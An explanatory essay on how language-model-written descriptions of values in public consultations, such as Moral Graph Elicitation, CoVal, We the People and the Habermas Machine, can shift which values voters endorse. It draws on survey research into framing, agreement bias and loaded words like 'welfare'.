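# How AI-Written Descriptions of Values Steer Which Values People Endorse

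## What it means for wording to steer a vote on values

Some public consultations ask people what they value and pass the answers to a language model, an AI system that writes text on request. The model turns the participants' own words, called *source statements*, into short texts called *value descriptions*. Other people then rate these descriptions or vote on them, and a vote, rating or choice in favour of a description is an *endorsement*. The organisers use the results to shape a policy or to decide how an AI system should behave. Most voters never see the source statements, so they judge the values by the model's wording.

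We the People, a consultation held across the United States in autumn 2025, worked roughly this way. More than 2,400 people from every congressional district gave over 1.6 million words of answers to questions about freedom and equality, according to the organiser, the Napolitan Institute (2025). AI models condensed the answers into 27 statements, most of which drew over 80% agreement, according to *AI polling*, a news story on the website of the radio station Power 107. Other projects use votes to choose the values an AI is trained on. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans and write up their values, then asked participants which values were wiser, with the aim of training a model on the values judged wiser. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) did train a language model, using principles from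 a representative sample of US adults.

Wording mattered in consultations before AI models wrote any of it. On Polis, an online consultation tool, participants write statements of up to 140 characters and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and noted that the organiser's opening statements "set the tone". But many different people can write most of the statements on Polis, and anyone who thinks an idea is badly worded can resubmit it in better words. When one model writes every description, the same habits of phrasing appear in all of them.

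*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out that the model in some systems writes new statements that are meant to be preferable, rather than only selecting among participants' statements. Tessler and colleagues designed their Habermas Machine, which drafts statements on behalf of a discussion group, "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings". Training towards that goal rewards any wording that wins approval, whatever the reason.

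### Why organisers use a model

The simplest reason is volume. Citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people and deliberative polls a few hundred, since they need trained facilitators, venues and money for participants. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that a model can summarise and cluster thousands of contributions, which would otherwise take teams of facilitators. Jigsaw, the Google incubator that helped to build We the People, describes the aim in *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* as combining the breadth of polls with the depth of focus groups. People can vote on 27 statements but not on 1.6 million words. In a pilot described in *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a model-based process reduced American opinion on chatbot personalisation to five statements.

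Raw answers are also hard to compare. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning people's stated values into principles for AI systems. Many of the original statements were too narrow, too informal or too mixed to use as written. One participant wanted AI to be friendly and uplifting, avoid vile or unethical responses, remember past conversations, and always be respectful. A voter who likes the friendliness but dislikes the memory has no good way to vote on that statement, so the method uses a model to split such answers into separate principles.

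Klingefjord and colleagues write that people asked about their values "usually resort to talking about goals, norms, rules or slogans". Their chatbot asked instead what a person pays attention to when making a choice, and 97% of participants ended up with a written value, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the procedure as "filtering out ideological slogans". This helps because people who would never vote for each other's slogans may still recognise each other's reasons. But someone who says that abortion is murder is stating a moral verdict, and a description of what she attends to when advising a friend may leave that verdict out. Participants could edit the text until it satisfied them, which protects the person described but leaves open how the text affects the people who vote on it.

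### Defining and measuring the effect

*Steering by wording* is a change in endorsement that the wording causes while the value described stays the same. Let E(v, w) be the share of voters who endorse value v when they read it under wording w. Take two wordings, w₁ and w₂, that are equally faithful to the source statement, meaning that they keep its content, strength, scope and exceptions equally well. The effect of using the first in place of the second is

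E(v, w₁) − E(v, w₂)

If 64% of voters endorse the value under wording w₁ and 57% endorse it under w₂, the effect is 7 percentage points. This effect is always relative to another wording, because a value can't be put to a vote without some wording. An organiser can therefore say that w₁ draws 7 points more support than w₂, but not that w₁ raised support 7 points above its true level.

The two shares have to come from comparable voters. Organisers usually ensure this with a *split-ballot experiment*, in which they give people different wordings of the same item at random and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance suggests that the wording affected the answers. When voters choose between two descriptions instead of rating one, the share also depends on the wording of the competing description, so that description has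 to stay the same across groups.

In a survey reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different surface wording, and the average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs. Only one pair showed a statistically significant difference. The result is a reason to take seriously the possibility that wording alone changes people's judgments, but the survey is far too small to estimate how large the effect usually is.

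### What can differ between two faithful wordings

Suppose a participant is asked how a chatbot should behave and says, "Be straight with people, even when it's bad news. But if somebody's in a really bad way, go easy." A model might write, "Tell people the truth, bad news included, and be gentle with anyone in distress."

*Framing* means presenting the same matter in different terms, or stressing different considerations within it. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) calls the first kind equivalence framing and the second emphasis framing. In equivalence framing, a writer might report that two-thirds of people win instead of reporting that one-third lose. For the chatbot, "do not keep the truth from people" would be a close counterpart to "tell people the truth". In emphasis framing, a politician might talk about the moral consequences of homelessness or about its economic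 ones. A description of the participant's value could likewise stress the candour or the gentleness. Both are in the source, but if a description stresses one so heavily that the other disappears, the value itself has changed.

One of the 27 statements from We the People defines equality as the same opportunity to succeed by one's own efforts, and adds that this does not guarantee the same results. Without that addition, the statement would make much the same point about opportunity but might appeal to different people. Choosing between logically equivalent wordings may also steer a vote. Brugman notes that a speaker's choice between two such wordings can reveal which side the speaker is on, and voters may well take a description's phrasing as a hint about what the organisers favour.

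*Vividness* is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a text is. An *exemplar* is a single case that illustrates a general claim or value. The two often occur together, as in "a frightened man who asks whether the lump is cancer gets a true answer, kindly given". But an exemplar can be barely vivid, as in "For example, a user asking about a test result", and a text can be very emotional without describing any particular case.

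### When the effect changes the outcome

Suppose that 62% of voters endorse value A and 58% endorse value B. If new wordings add 5 points to both, A still leads, 67 to 63. If a new wording adds 5 points to B alone, B leads, 63 to 62. The gap between two values changes by the difference between their wording effects, so the order reverses here only if B gains over 4 points more than A does. Even a 20-point effect leaves the ranking unchanged if it is the same for every value.

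Equal effects still matter where a threshold decides. Say the organisers adopt every value that at least 60% of voters endorse:

| Wording | Value A | Value B | First place | Adopted at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 58% | A | A only |
| Adds 5 points to both | 67% | 63% | A | A and B |
| Adds 5 points to B only | 62% | 63% | B | A and B |

The second row is easy to miss. Nothing has happened to the ranking, and yet B has become policy.

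Real processes often use both thresholds and rankings. Klingefjord and colleagues apply a threshold when they count one value as wiser than another if a majority of participants agree, and then they rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages. The main figure from We the People, over 80% agreement on most statements, also works like a threshold, because the organisers presented the results as evidence that the country is less divided than it looks. At the unveiling, a woman in the audience objected that the statements were "very general, feel-good kinds of claims" and asked how the same people would line up on gun control or immigration. If general wording raises agreement with every statement equally, the ranking stays the same, but the conclusion about national agreement is weaker than it seems. Whether that happened is impossible to tell from the agreement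 figures alone.

### Misstatement, steering and clarity

If the model had written "always tell people the truth, however much it hurts" for the participant who wanted a straight-talking chatbot, it would have dropped the participant's exception and made the rest stronger. People who vote for that sentence are endorsing a different value, so the formula above does not apply to it. This failure of fidelity is called a *misstatement*, and it can happen in ordinary circumstances. In the example that Bell and colleagues print, a participant asked for friendliness, decency, memory and respect, but none of the three principles drawn from that answer includes respect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which drew on 3,000 written opinions about ten questions, found that model-written summaries tend to under-represent minority stances.

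Organisers can also fail to find out whether their wording matches what participants meant. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people and turned their rankings and comments into proposed changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not perfectly match what they meant. Testing the proposals on voters would not have helped much, because voters who have never seen the original responses cannot notice what the proposals leave out, so someone has to compare the two.

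The sentence about the frightened man and the lump poses a different problem. The participant might approve it, and independent judges might find it as faithful as the plain version. Comparing it with the source statement would reveal no error, yet mentioning the lump could win votes that the plain version would lose. This effect can be detected only by comparing how people vote on the two wordings, and it is the reason we need the idea of steering by wording.

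Suppose the model had first written "calibrate candour to the user's affective state", and the plain version then gained 10 points over it. The formula gives those 10 points the same weight as 10 points won by the lump, but some of the new votes may come from people who now understand what they are voting on. An organiser has no reason to remove that part of the effect. However, clear text also tends to be persuasive, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) summarises an evaluation of the Habermas Machine in which people preferred the AI-written group statements to those of human mediators, and also rated them higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. Better content, easier reading or more persuasive phrasing could each produce that pattern. When Bell and colleagues asked people to choose between two whole sets of principles,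 5 of the 20 responses in favour of the less popular set cited its concision or ease of interpretation, which has little to do with the values in it.

Asking voters about a concrete case helps show whether a new wording gains support by improving their understanding. For instance, researchers can ask what the value would have the chatbot do when a distressed user asks about a bad diagnosis. If endorsement rises and more voters answer correctly, better understanding is a plausible cause. If endorsement rises without more correct answers, something else in the wording is probably responsible. A clearer wording can lose votes too, once people see what they would be agreeing to. The descriptions also need to be equally clear across values. A model that explains value A well and value B badly gives A the kind of unequal advantage that reverses rankings, even if everything it wrote about A helps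 the reader.

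## Finding every point where the model chooses the words

An auditor can trace a consultation backwards from its result. She picks one value that did well, finds the exact text people voted on, and establishes who or what wrote it and from what material. She then does the same for that material, and continues until she reaches words a participant typed. She lists each step where different words could have changed somebody's vote. She also lists steps where different words could have changed how the organisers interpreted the vote, because models sometimes rewrite a description after people have rated it.

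Besides the description, voters read a question and perhaps some example answers or an explanation, and a model may have written any of these. So w in E(v, w) has to cover everything a voter reads before answering.

Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues tried on 500 Americans, is a good first case because a model writes text at almost every step.

### The interview and the card

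Each participant chose one of three requests that someone might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent wants a ten-year-old to stop playing on his computer and do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the interview, then asked what ChatGPT should consider when it replies.

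When a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If that failed, it could ask for a story from the participant's own life or about somebody the participant admires. Participants can pick up the wording of these questions. In the interview behind a card called "Religious Adherence", GPT-4 asks whether consulting the Bible makes the participant more confident in her decisions, and she replies that it does, in almost the same words. The phrase then looks like part of her own statement, so anyone comparing the card with the transcript needs to check which ideas she volunteered and which she only agreed to.

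A second prompt turns the conversation into a values card. It keeps only the considerations that matter to the participant for their own sake and drops merely practical ones. The card's format has no set place for exceptions, though participants could ask for changes.

The list on the card makes a value more precise than a single word could. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with three cards that could all come from people who say they value honesty. "Epistemic Humility" is about matching claims to evidence, "Honest Exchange" is about avoiding misunderstanding, and "Embodied Authenticity" is about speaking from the heart even when it feels risky. A voter who saw only the word "honesty" would miss that these are different values. But the cards also differ in tone. "Epistemic Humility" talks about the limits of the methods behind a claim, while "Embodied Authenticity" talks about words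 that "resonate in my body". If "Embodied Authenticity" beat "Epistemic Humility", we couldn't tell from the result alone whether voters preferred the value or the way it was written.

### One card for many people

The process merges duplicate cards so that participants with the same value end up supporting the same card. The pool starts empty. After each interview, the system drafts a new card and searches the pool for cards whose lists have a similar meaning before showing the participant a card. A model then judges whether any of them expresses the same value. To count as the same, two cards must direct attention to exactly the same things, at roughly the same level of detail, and the participant behind one would probably have to feel that the other fully captures her concern. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents her. Otherwise,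 her own card joins the pool.

Early participants have an accidental influence, because the first person to express a value gets a card written from her interview, and later participants with the same value are matched to that text. Since 97% of the 500 participants arrived at a card and the final pool held 85 values, the average card represented between five and six people. Only pooled cards were put to the vote. The initial search also ignores the title and summary, which are probably the first things a voter reads, so two cards with matching lists could still make quite different first impressions.

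When Klingefjord and colleagues checked the merged cards with participants, 95% felt that theirs represented them well. This is good evidence against gross mismatches but weaker evidence about wording, because participants matched to an existing card judged it without seeing the draft for comparison.

### The story beside each vote

Before anyone votes, the model also writes short descriptions of context, such as "When advising someone in distress". Participants judge which of two values is wiser in that context, so its wording can favour one. The girl in the abortion request does not say she is distressed. If the model describes her that way, it gives values about comfort an advantage they would not have under "when someone asks for help with a decision".

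The next and largest piece of persuasive text is a story, written by GPT-4, about somebody who moves from one value to another. Klingefjord and colleagues used it to ask participants whether the second value clarifies what really mattered about the first, or balances it with something else that matters, rather than simply which value they liked better. If the second value does either, a person who makes the move would no longer need the first.

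GPT-4 first groups cards when one could plausibly be a wiser version of another. For a pair of cards, it identifies what both values were really about, what the person came to understand about the first value, and how each item on the first card's list changes under the second value. It then combines these answers into a short first-person story. The system showed each participant three stories close to their own value, along with the relevant cards. For each story, participants were asked whether the person had become wiser, and they answered yes, no or not sure.

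GPT-4 was instructed to generate transitions that "seem like plausible gains in wisdom". So besides choosing which value the person gives up, the model supplies a reason and usually some sign that life has improved. In the one story the paper prints, the narrator leaves discipline for curiosity and stops feeling exhausted, though neither value's card mentions exhaustion. Voters are asked about the narrator, but the process counts their answers as judgments about the two values. A voter might reasonably think that this narrator had learned something and still doubt that curiosity is generally the wiser value.

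The paper defends the stories by comparing them with deliberative democracy, where people make better-informed judgements because they hear each other's reasons before they vote. In a follow-up survey, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. This defence has some merit, because a judgement of wisdom should rest on reasons. Asking people to choose between two cards without the stories would be easier, but it might only record which title sounds nicer.

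In a citizens' assembly, someone who values discipline can answer a person who has given it up. Here, a model writes all the reasons, and they all support the same change. The participants who "learn from each other" are reading the model's guess at how a person might move between two of their values.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They call the method's susceptibility to model bias an obvious drawback and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants, which the 2024 trial did not measure. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' own interviews. That would at least stop the model from inventing the happy ending, though a person or a model would still have to choose and trim the stories.

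If a good story could persuade people to endorse any change of value, the trial's votes should contain many cycles, such as A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. They contained only one small cycle. This is reassuring only if GPT-4 wrote stories in both directions between values. If it always wrote about people moving from discipline to curiosity, for example, the votes would be consistent whether or not the stories were doing the persuading.

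Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a future superintelligent AI could propose new values and new transitions for people to check, and they cite the story votes as evidence that people can assess such claims. That inference holds only if voters can tell a real gain in wisdom from a well-told story.

### From votes to a ranking

When a majority of participants agree that one value is wiser than another in a given context, the process draws an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. Each arrow is called an edge, and the whole network is called a moral graph. The final graph had 100 edges.

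If 500 participants each judged three stories, they made at most 1,500 judgements. Over 100 edges, that is an average of at most 15 per edge, and fewer if some judgements went to comparisons that never produced an edge. If 8 of 15 voters say yes, one changed answer removes the edge. A wording effect of 7 percentage points, like the one in the earlier example, would be about one voter in fifteen.

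PageRank then turns the arrows into a ranking. Every value starts with the same score. In each round, most of each value's score moves along its outgoing arrows, and the rest is shared evenly among all the values, until the scores settle. A value ends up with a high score if many arrows point to it, especially arrows from other high-scoring values. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking the people they name the same question, instead of holding a direct vote.

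Suppose that values A and B each have an arrow to C, and C has an arrow to D. With the usual setting, in which a value passes on 85% of its score, the results are as follows:

| Arrows | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→C, B→C, C→D | 12.5% | 12.5% | 34% | 41% |
| A→C, B→C only | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47% | 17.5% |

D wins the first row because of one arrow. If the vote for that arrow had been 8 to 7, and one of the eight had found the story unconvincing, D would have fallen from first place to a tie for last. A small wording effect would stay small in a simple count of votes, but here it can spread along a chain of arrows.

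The authors designed it that way to let expertise rise. They identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These participants most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of the conversations. As more people took part, that value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the authors counted direct votes. This could be what they hoped for, with each judgement leading a little closer to the people who know most. But the rise depends on a series of edges, each based on a story, and stories that were merely persuasive would produce the same rise along the same route.

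### What the 89% figures measure

The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1% of participants felt afterward that it had represented them well. The paper also reports a separate 89% figure, which it describes in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, 89% is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. The second claim is much stronger, because someone can think the result is fair and still prefer her own value.

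On either reading, the figures are little evidence about the effect of wording, because the study did not vary it. A participant can feel well represented by her own card while the story next to it shifts votes to another card. Persuasion also tends to raise approval of the outcome, since people convinced by a story that curiosity is wiser will probably think it fair that curiosity won.

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two consultations on Polis with 300 people each, and their own process scored higher on all the relevant survey questions. That comparison is useful for choosing between the two processes, but it cannot isolate the effect of the stories or the cards, because the interview, the format and the voting method also differed.

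In another test, participants chose which cards would be wise to apply in their scenario, from a mix of cards written for that scenario and for the other two. They picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3% of the time. The paper concludes that the values generalise to new situations. That may be true, but phrasing that sounds good in any situation would give the same result.

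### Supplied criteria in CoVal

In Moral Graph Elicitation, every card begins with something a participant said. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, instead gave participants ready-made texts to rate. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read up to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four model-written answers and then rated six supplied criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, with negative numbers meaning "avoid this". They could also write their own criteria.

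People thought about criteria only after reading four model-written answers, so fewer of them were likely to think of a consideration missing from all four. They then learned from the supplied criteria what sort of thing a criterion is. Hitzig and colleagues warn that these items "may anchor responses", meaning they may pull people's answers towards what is already on the screen, and may miss concerns specific to a request.

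Participants never saw each other's criteria, so the only person who rated a written-in criterion was the one who wrote it. That gives the supplied wording an advantage in the scoring as well. In the full version of the dataset, an item contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

A supplied criterion with an average rating of 8 from 16 people contributes 8 × 2 = 16. If a participant writes her own criterion and rates it 8, it contributes 8, and even the maximum rating would raise that only to 10. The written-in criterion could not have collected 16 ratings, however good it was, although it is sensible to trust an average of 16 ratings more than a single rating.

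So it matters who wrote the supplied criteria. Hitzig and colleagues call them "pre-generated", and OpenAI, in its earlier account of the same study, calls them "pre-written". Neither says whether a person or a model wrote them, so an auditor would have to ask.

CoVal also rewords criteria after collecting the ratings. It has a full set, which averages 15.4 criteria per request, and a core version with up to four. To make the core version, a language model, with human review, first rewrites every criterion so that a high rating always means "do this". It then merges overlapping criteria, adjusting their scores, and keeps the best-rated ones that do not conflict. Hitzig and colleagues print examples of both versions side by side, so readers can see how the wording changes.

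Some of the rewriting is harmless. For a question about universal basic income, participants gave a negative rating to an answer that "hints that those less-well off are lazy", and the core version has a criterion not to imply that they are lazy. In another example, the rewriting makes a criterion stronger. A manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The full version has a criterion to avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes, while the core version has one to challenge them. A brief refusal that never mentions stereotypes would meet the full version's criterion but not the core version's. The change may come from merging that criterion with others that asked for a moral objection or for examples of successful women.

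In the basic income example, the emphasis changes between the full criteria and the core version. Under one full criterion, the answer should treat the possibility that basic income reduces work incentives as a serious consideration. Another included a suggestion for a payment that prevents starvation but does not cover all of a person's bills, so that people still have a reason to work. Under the core version, the answer should discuss work-incentive effects, "including how subsistence-level UBI designs can preserve incentives", which pairs the concern with a way to address it. Someone who rated the first criterion highly might rate the combination differently, but her rating still helps to put the combination in the core.

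In a follow-up test of how well the criteria predict people's preferences, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the full criteria matched the participants' ordering at 0.75 and the core criteria at 0.76, and the two versions agreed on about 90% of pairs. The rewriting therefore kept most of the information needed to predict which answer people prefer. But participants ranked the answers, not the rewritten criteria. A criterion can become stronger or change its emphasis without changing which of three answers comes first, so the core criteria are easier to defend as a scoring tool than as a record of what people endorsed.

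### The declaration from We the People

Participants in We the People took part in three online rounds over a little more than five weeks. They answered questions in their own words, reacted to historic statements about freedom and equality, and responded to one another. At the end, according to Jigsaw, they voted on propositions that AI had generated from all the conversations.

Jigsaw has published a set of tools for this kind of work, which other organisers can also use. It names We the People as a case study but does not say, in its description of the tools, which ones that project used. One tool runs interviews with AI-written follow-up questions. Others sort the answers into topics, extract quotations, and score the quotations for qualities such as reasoning and curiosity. Google's model Gemini then writes propositions, and a "simulated jury" predicts how much participants would agree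 with each one, so that the organiser can find statements "likely to receive broad agreement". An optional last tool rewrites propositions in simpler language.

The jury step changes how to interpret a later vote. If a model writes many propositions and an organiser puts only the most promising to the public, high agreement is partly a product of the selection. The vote shows that statements with high agreement exist, which may be all the organiser wants to know, but not that Americans agree about most of what they discussed. When the jury compares two wordings of the same idea, it will also tend to keep the one that is easier to agree with.

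Scott Rasmussen, the institute's founder, writes in Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026) that the organisers adopted a statement if the representatives of at least two-thirds of the 435 congressional districts approved it. With 2,409 participants, most districts had only five or six. If each district had five, three of the five were enough for approval, and opinion was the same everywhere, a statement with 60% support nationally would win about 68% of districts and just pass. A statement with 55% support would win about 59% and fail, so a wording effect of 5 points can decide the result when a statement is near the threshold.

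Most of the 27 statements passed easily, with over 80% agreement. Wording would have to account for more than 20 percentage points of that agreement for a plainer version to fail, so steering of ordinary size probably doesn't explain why they passed. It could still explain some of their agreement, and it could have kept out other statements that nobody will now read.

Some of the wording was already famous. Power 107 reports that the first statement is a lightly modernised line from the Declaration of Independence, and that another, "We should be judged by the content of our character", follows Martin Luther King Jr. Rasmussen said the King statement was the only one that no district opposed. That may be because nearly everyone holds the value, but the wording may also have helped. Few Americans can read the sentence as a plain description of a value, and voting against it can feel like voting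 against King. A version without his phrasing would have shown how much of the support was for the idea.

Jigsaw had planned for several conversations to lead to a final declaration in July 2026. In April, Napolitan News Service's *Napolitan Institute to Present Declaration of American Ideals* (2026) announced a declaration drawn from the We the People conversation. Rasmussen presented it to the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia on 23 April and wrote that the society would display it publicly alongside its historic manuscripts. The Napolitan Institute had earlier reported that 94% of participants felt represented in the conversation. The figure reflects their view of the process as a whole and was published months before the declaration.

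### Choosing drafts by predicted approval in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine of Tessler and colleagues is designed to select wording that wins votes, whereas in the designs so far such wording is mostly a side effect. The system drafts several statements on behalf of a discussion group, predicts how the members would rate each one, and puts forward a draft with high predicted ratings.

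This kind of selection makes even small wording effects larger. Ten drafts might have the same content and equal fidelity, but differ in wording that moves approval up or down with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the effects are normally distributed and the predictions are perfect, the draft with the highest predicted approval will on average be 4.6 points above a typical draft. If the predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 with actual approval, the gain is still about 2.3 points.

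Selecting drafts by predicted approval also favours better content. A draft that includes the minority's main concern should win more approval than one that ignores it, and the machine is meant to find such drafts. Group members can also judge the result well because they know what they said, unlike a voter reading a stranger's value for the first time. But a predicted rating is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a draft scored well because it included someone's concern or because it blurred it.

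### A list of entry points

The table lists the steps from all four designs. For any consultation, an auditor would fill in the text at each step, who or what wrote it, and whether voters saw it.

| Step | Choice of words | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interview (Moral Graph Elicitation, Jigsaw's tools) | Follow-up questions and paraphrases | Participants adopt the model's phrases, which then pass for their own |
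| Example answers (CoVal) | Which considerations the answers raise | People look for criteria among the points they have just read |
| Value description (all four) | Title, tone, emphasis, examples | One value sounds warmer, clearer or more serious than another |
| Familiar phrasing (We the People) | Lines from famous texts | Voters endorse the speaker or the tradition as well as the value |
| Supplied items (CoVal) | Ready-made criteria for everyone to rate | They anchor answers and collect more ratings than participants' own criteria |
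| Merging before the vote (Moral Graph Elicitation) | Which existing card stands for a group | One early wording carries the votes for everybody with that value |
| Context (Moral Graph Elicitation) | How to describe the situation | Values that suit the description gain an advantage |
| Story (Moral Graph Elicitation) | Who changes, in which direction, and how it turns out | Voters respond to the narrator's success |
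| Selection (Jigsaw's tools, Habermas Machine) | Which draft to keep | Small gains from wording accumulate, and less agreeable versions disappear |
| Simplification (Jigsaw's tools) | Which qualifications to cut | Voters understand more, or endorse a broader claim than anyone made |
| Threshold and ranking (Moral Graph Elicitation, We the People) | No new words | A shift of one or two votes can add an edge, carry a district or change the winner |
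| Rewriting after the vote (CoVal) | Positive form, merged items | Ratings of one text become support for another |

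## How framing and word choice change answers

Once an auditor has found the text that people voted on, she can ask how else the model might have written it. Suppose a participant says, "If somebody's broke, it should just tell them what help they can claim. No lectures. They're entitled to it, and it's cheaper than letting things get worse." A plain value description might read, "When people are short of money, tell them what help they can claim, and don't lecture them." The model could also have written any of these:

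| Change | Rewritten description |
|---|---|
| A prohibition replaces the instruction | "When people are short of money, don't leave them unaware of the help they can claim, and don't lecture them." |
| A title introduces the value | "Dignity First: When people are short of money, tell them what help they can claim, and don't lecture them." |
| The beneficiaries get another name | "When people qualify for welfare, tell them what they can claim, and don't lecture them." |
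| A reason follows | "When people are short of money, tell them what help they can claim, and don't lecture them, because they are entitled to it." |

Judges might find most of these as faithful as the plain version. The welfare one is doubtful, because "help" could include a food bank or debt advice, but "welfare" probably doesn't. Survey researchers have measured changes like these since at least 1941, mostly by giving comparable groups different wordings of a policy question.

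### Forbidding and allowing

Donald Rugg published the best-known early comparison of question wordings in 1941. When interviewers asked Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% said no. In a comparable group asked whether the country should forbid such speeches, only 46% said yes. Forbidding a speech means the same as not allowing it, yet the answers differed by 16 points.

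Many researchers later repeated the comparison, including Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. Holleman's meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), describes the usual pattern, in which people answer "no" to a "forbid" question more readily than "yes". But the size and direction of the difference vary from question to question.

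Indifferent people may explain a good part of why "allow" and "forbid" questions get different answers. Suppose 30% of voters want a chatbot to give advice on claiming benefits, 40% object and 30% are indifferent. The indifferent voters don't want to endorse anything, so they say no to whichever question they get. If the organisers ask "Should we allow this?", 30% say yes, and if they ask "Should we forbid this?", 60% say no. The organisers could report either that only 30% would allow the advice or that 60% oppose a ban. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* supports this account with four experiments on 1,008 German adults.

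*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* adds that people bring similar attitudes to questions about allowing something and questions about forbidding it, but translate those attitudes differently into the available answers. Both kinds of question are equally valid. Mixing them causes a problem in a consultation: if a model writes some values as permissions and others as bans, voters' answers no longer mean the same thing from one value to the next.

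Negative wording can matter even without a strong verb like "forbid". Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, asked people to judge how readable a text was. Respondents disagreed with negative items more readily than they agreed with positive ones, so the same text was rated better when the question was negative. This is a reason for caution about CoVal's rewriting of negatively rated criteria as positive ones, since people may not reject "lectures the user" and endorse "avoids lecturing the user" at the same rate. Kamoen and colleagues also found that positive, negative and bipolar questions all gave reliable answers, which suggests that organisers can use either positive or negative wording if they use it throughout.

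None of this predicts whether the prohibition in the table would get more votes than the plain version. Someone who agrees with either one wants the chatbot to tell people about the help. The prohibition is also harder to read because it has two negatives, and it could lose votes for that reason alone.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

In the 1970s, Schuman and Presser asked some Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% did. They asked others whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame, and about 57% did. If the two groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard. Researchers call this tendency to agree acquiescence, or agreement bias.

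Agreement bias is a serious problem for any process that shows people one statement at a time and counts how many approve. If the bias raised approval of every statement equally, it would affect only which statements passed a threshold. But on a contested question, the model has to choose which side to state. If a consultation had required a simple majority, it could have adopted either the view that individuals are more to blame for crime or the opposite view, depending on which sentence the model wrote.

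Asking people to choose between the two statements removes most of this problem, since they can't agree with both. Each story vote in Moral Graph Elicitation also concerns a pair of values, but participants could say yes to any story. Someone inclined to agree would have said yes to a move from discipline to curiosity and might also have said yes to the reverse.

### Loaded names

Replacing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" in a question about government spending produces one of the largest wording effects in survey research. In 1985 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked some people about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". Smith reports in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* that 19.3% thought the government spent too little on welfare, while 64.7% thought it spent too little on assistance to the poor.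 Across several surveys from 1968 onwards, the gap averaged 39 percentage points. Americans also rated people on welfare nearly 20 degrees lower than poor people on a 0-to-100-degree "feeling thermometer".

Smith tested the common explanation that "welfare" is a code word for race. Attitudes to race did predict opinions about spending on welfare, but they predicted opinions about assistance to the poor equally well, so they can't explain the difference between the two. In most years, though, people who opposed increasing welfare spending were more likely to feel overtaxed, whereas people who opposed increasing spending on the poor were, if anything, slightly less likely to feel that way. Smith concluded that "welfare" also makes people think of waste and perhaps of bureaucracy.

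If he was right, part of the 45-point gap in 1985 arose because many respondents were judging a government programme in one version and a group of people in the other, not because the wording steered them. An auditor who finds "welfare" in a description should therefore first check whether the participant was talking about a programme. If she was talking about people who are broke, the description has added a programme she never mentioned.

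Less notorious words can have the same effect. Smith cites surveys in which 46% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in "colleges" but only 29% in "professors", and 48% in "the military" but only 21% in "military leaders". A model makes a similar substitution when it turns "listen to the science" into "defer to scientists". In 1989, Kenneth Rasinski analysed further wording experiments from the General Social Survey and found more support for spending on "halting the rising crime rate" than on "law enforcement". Halting the rise in crime is a goal that nearly everyone shares, while law enforcement is a means of reaching it. Titles of value descriptions also tend to name goals, so a title like "Dignity First" is hard to vote against.

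Changing a loaded word doesn't always change the answers. In *Government Welfare* (2024), YouGov asked 1,110 American adults a series of questions about government programmes, randomly using either "welfare" or "assistance", and found no significant difference between the versions. With about 555 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a gap of 5 points, but it would have detected one close to 45 points.

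The word "welfare" may put people off less than it did in 1985. But the two experiments also changed different things. YouGov kept the word "government" in both versions and often named the same recipients, such as students or people who are homeless, while the General Social Survey mentioned the poor in only one version. Perhaps naming the poor accounted for much of the difference in 1985. AP-NORC's *Many Believe Poverty and Homelessness Are Increasing* (2025) found that 54% of Americans think the government spends too little on helping those in need, but it doesn't settle the question because it has no "welfare" version for comparison.

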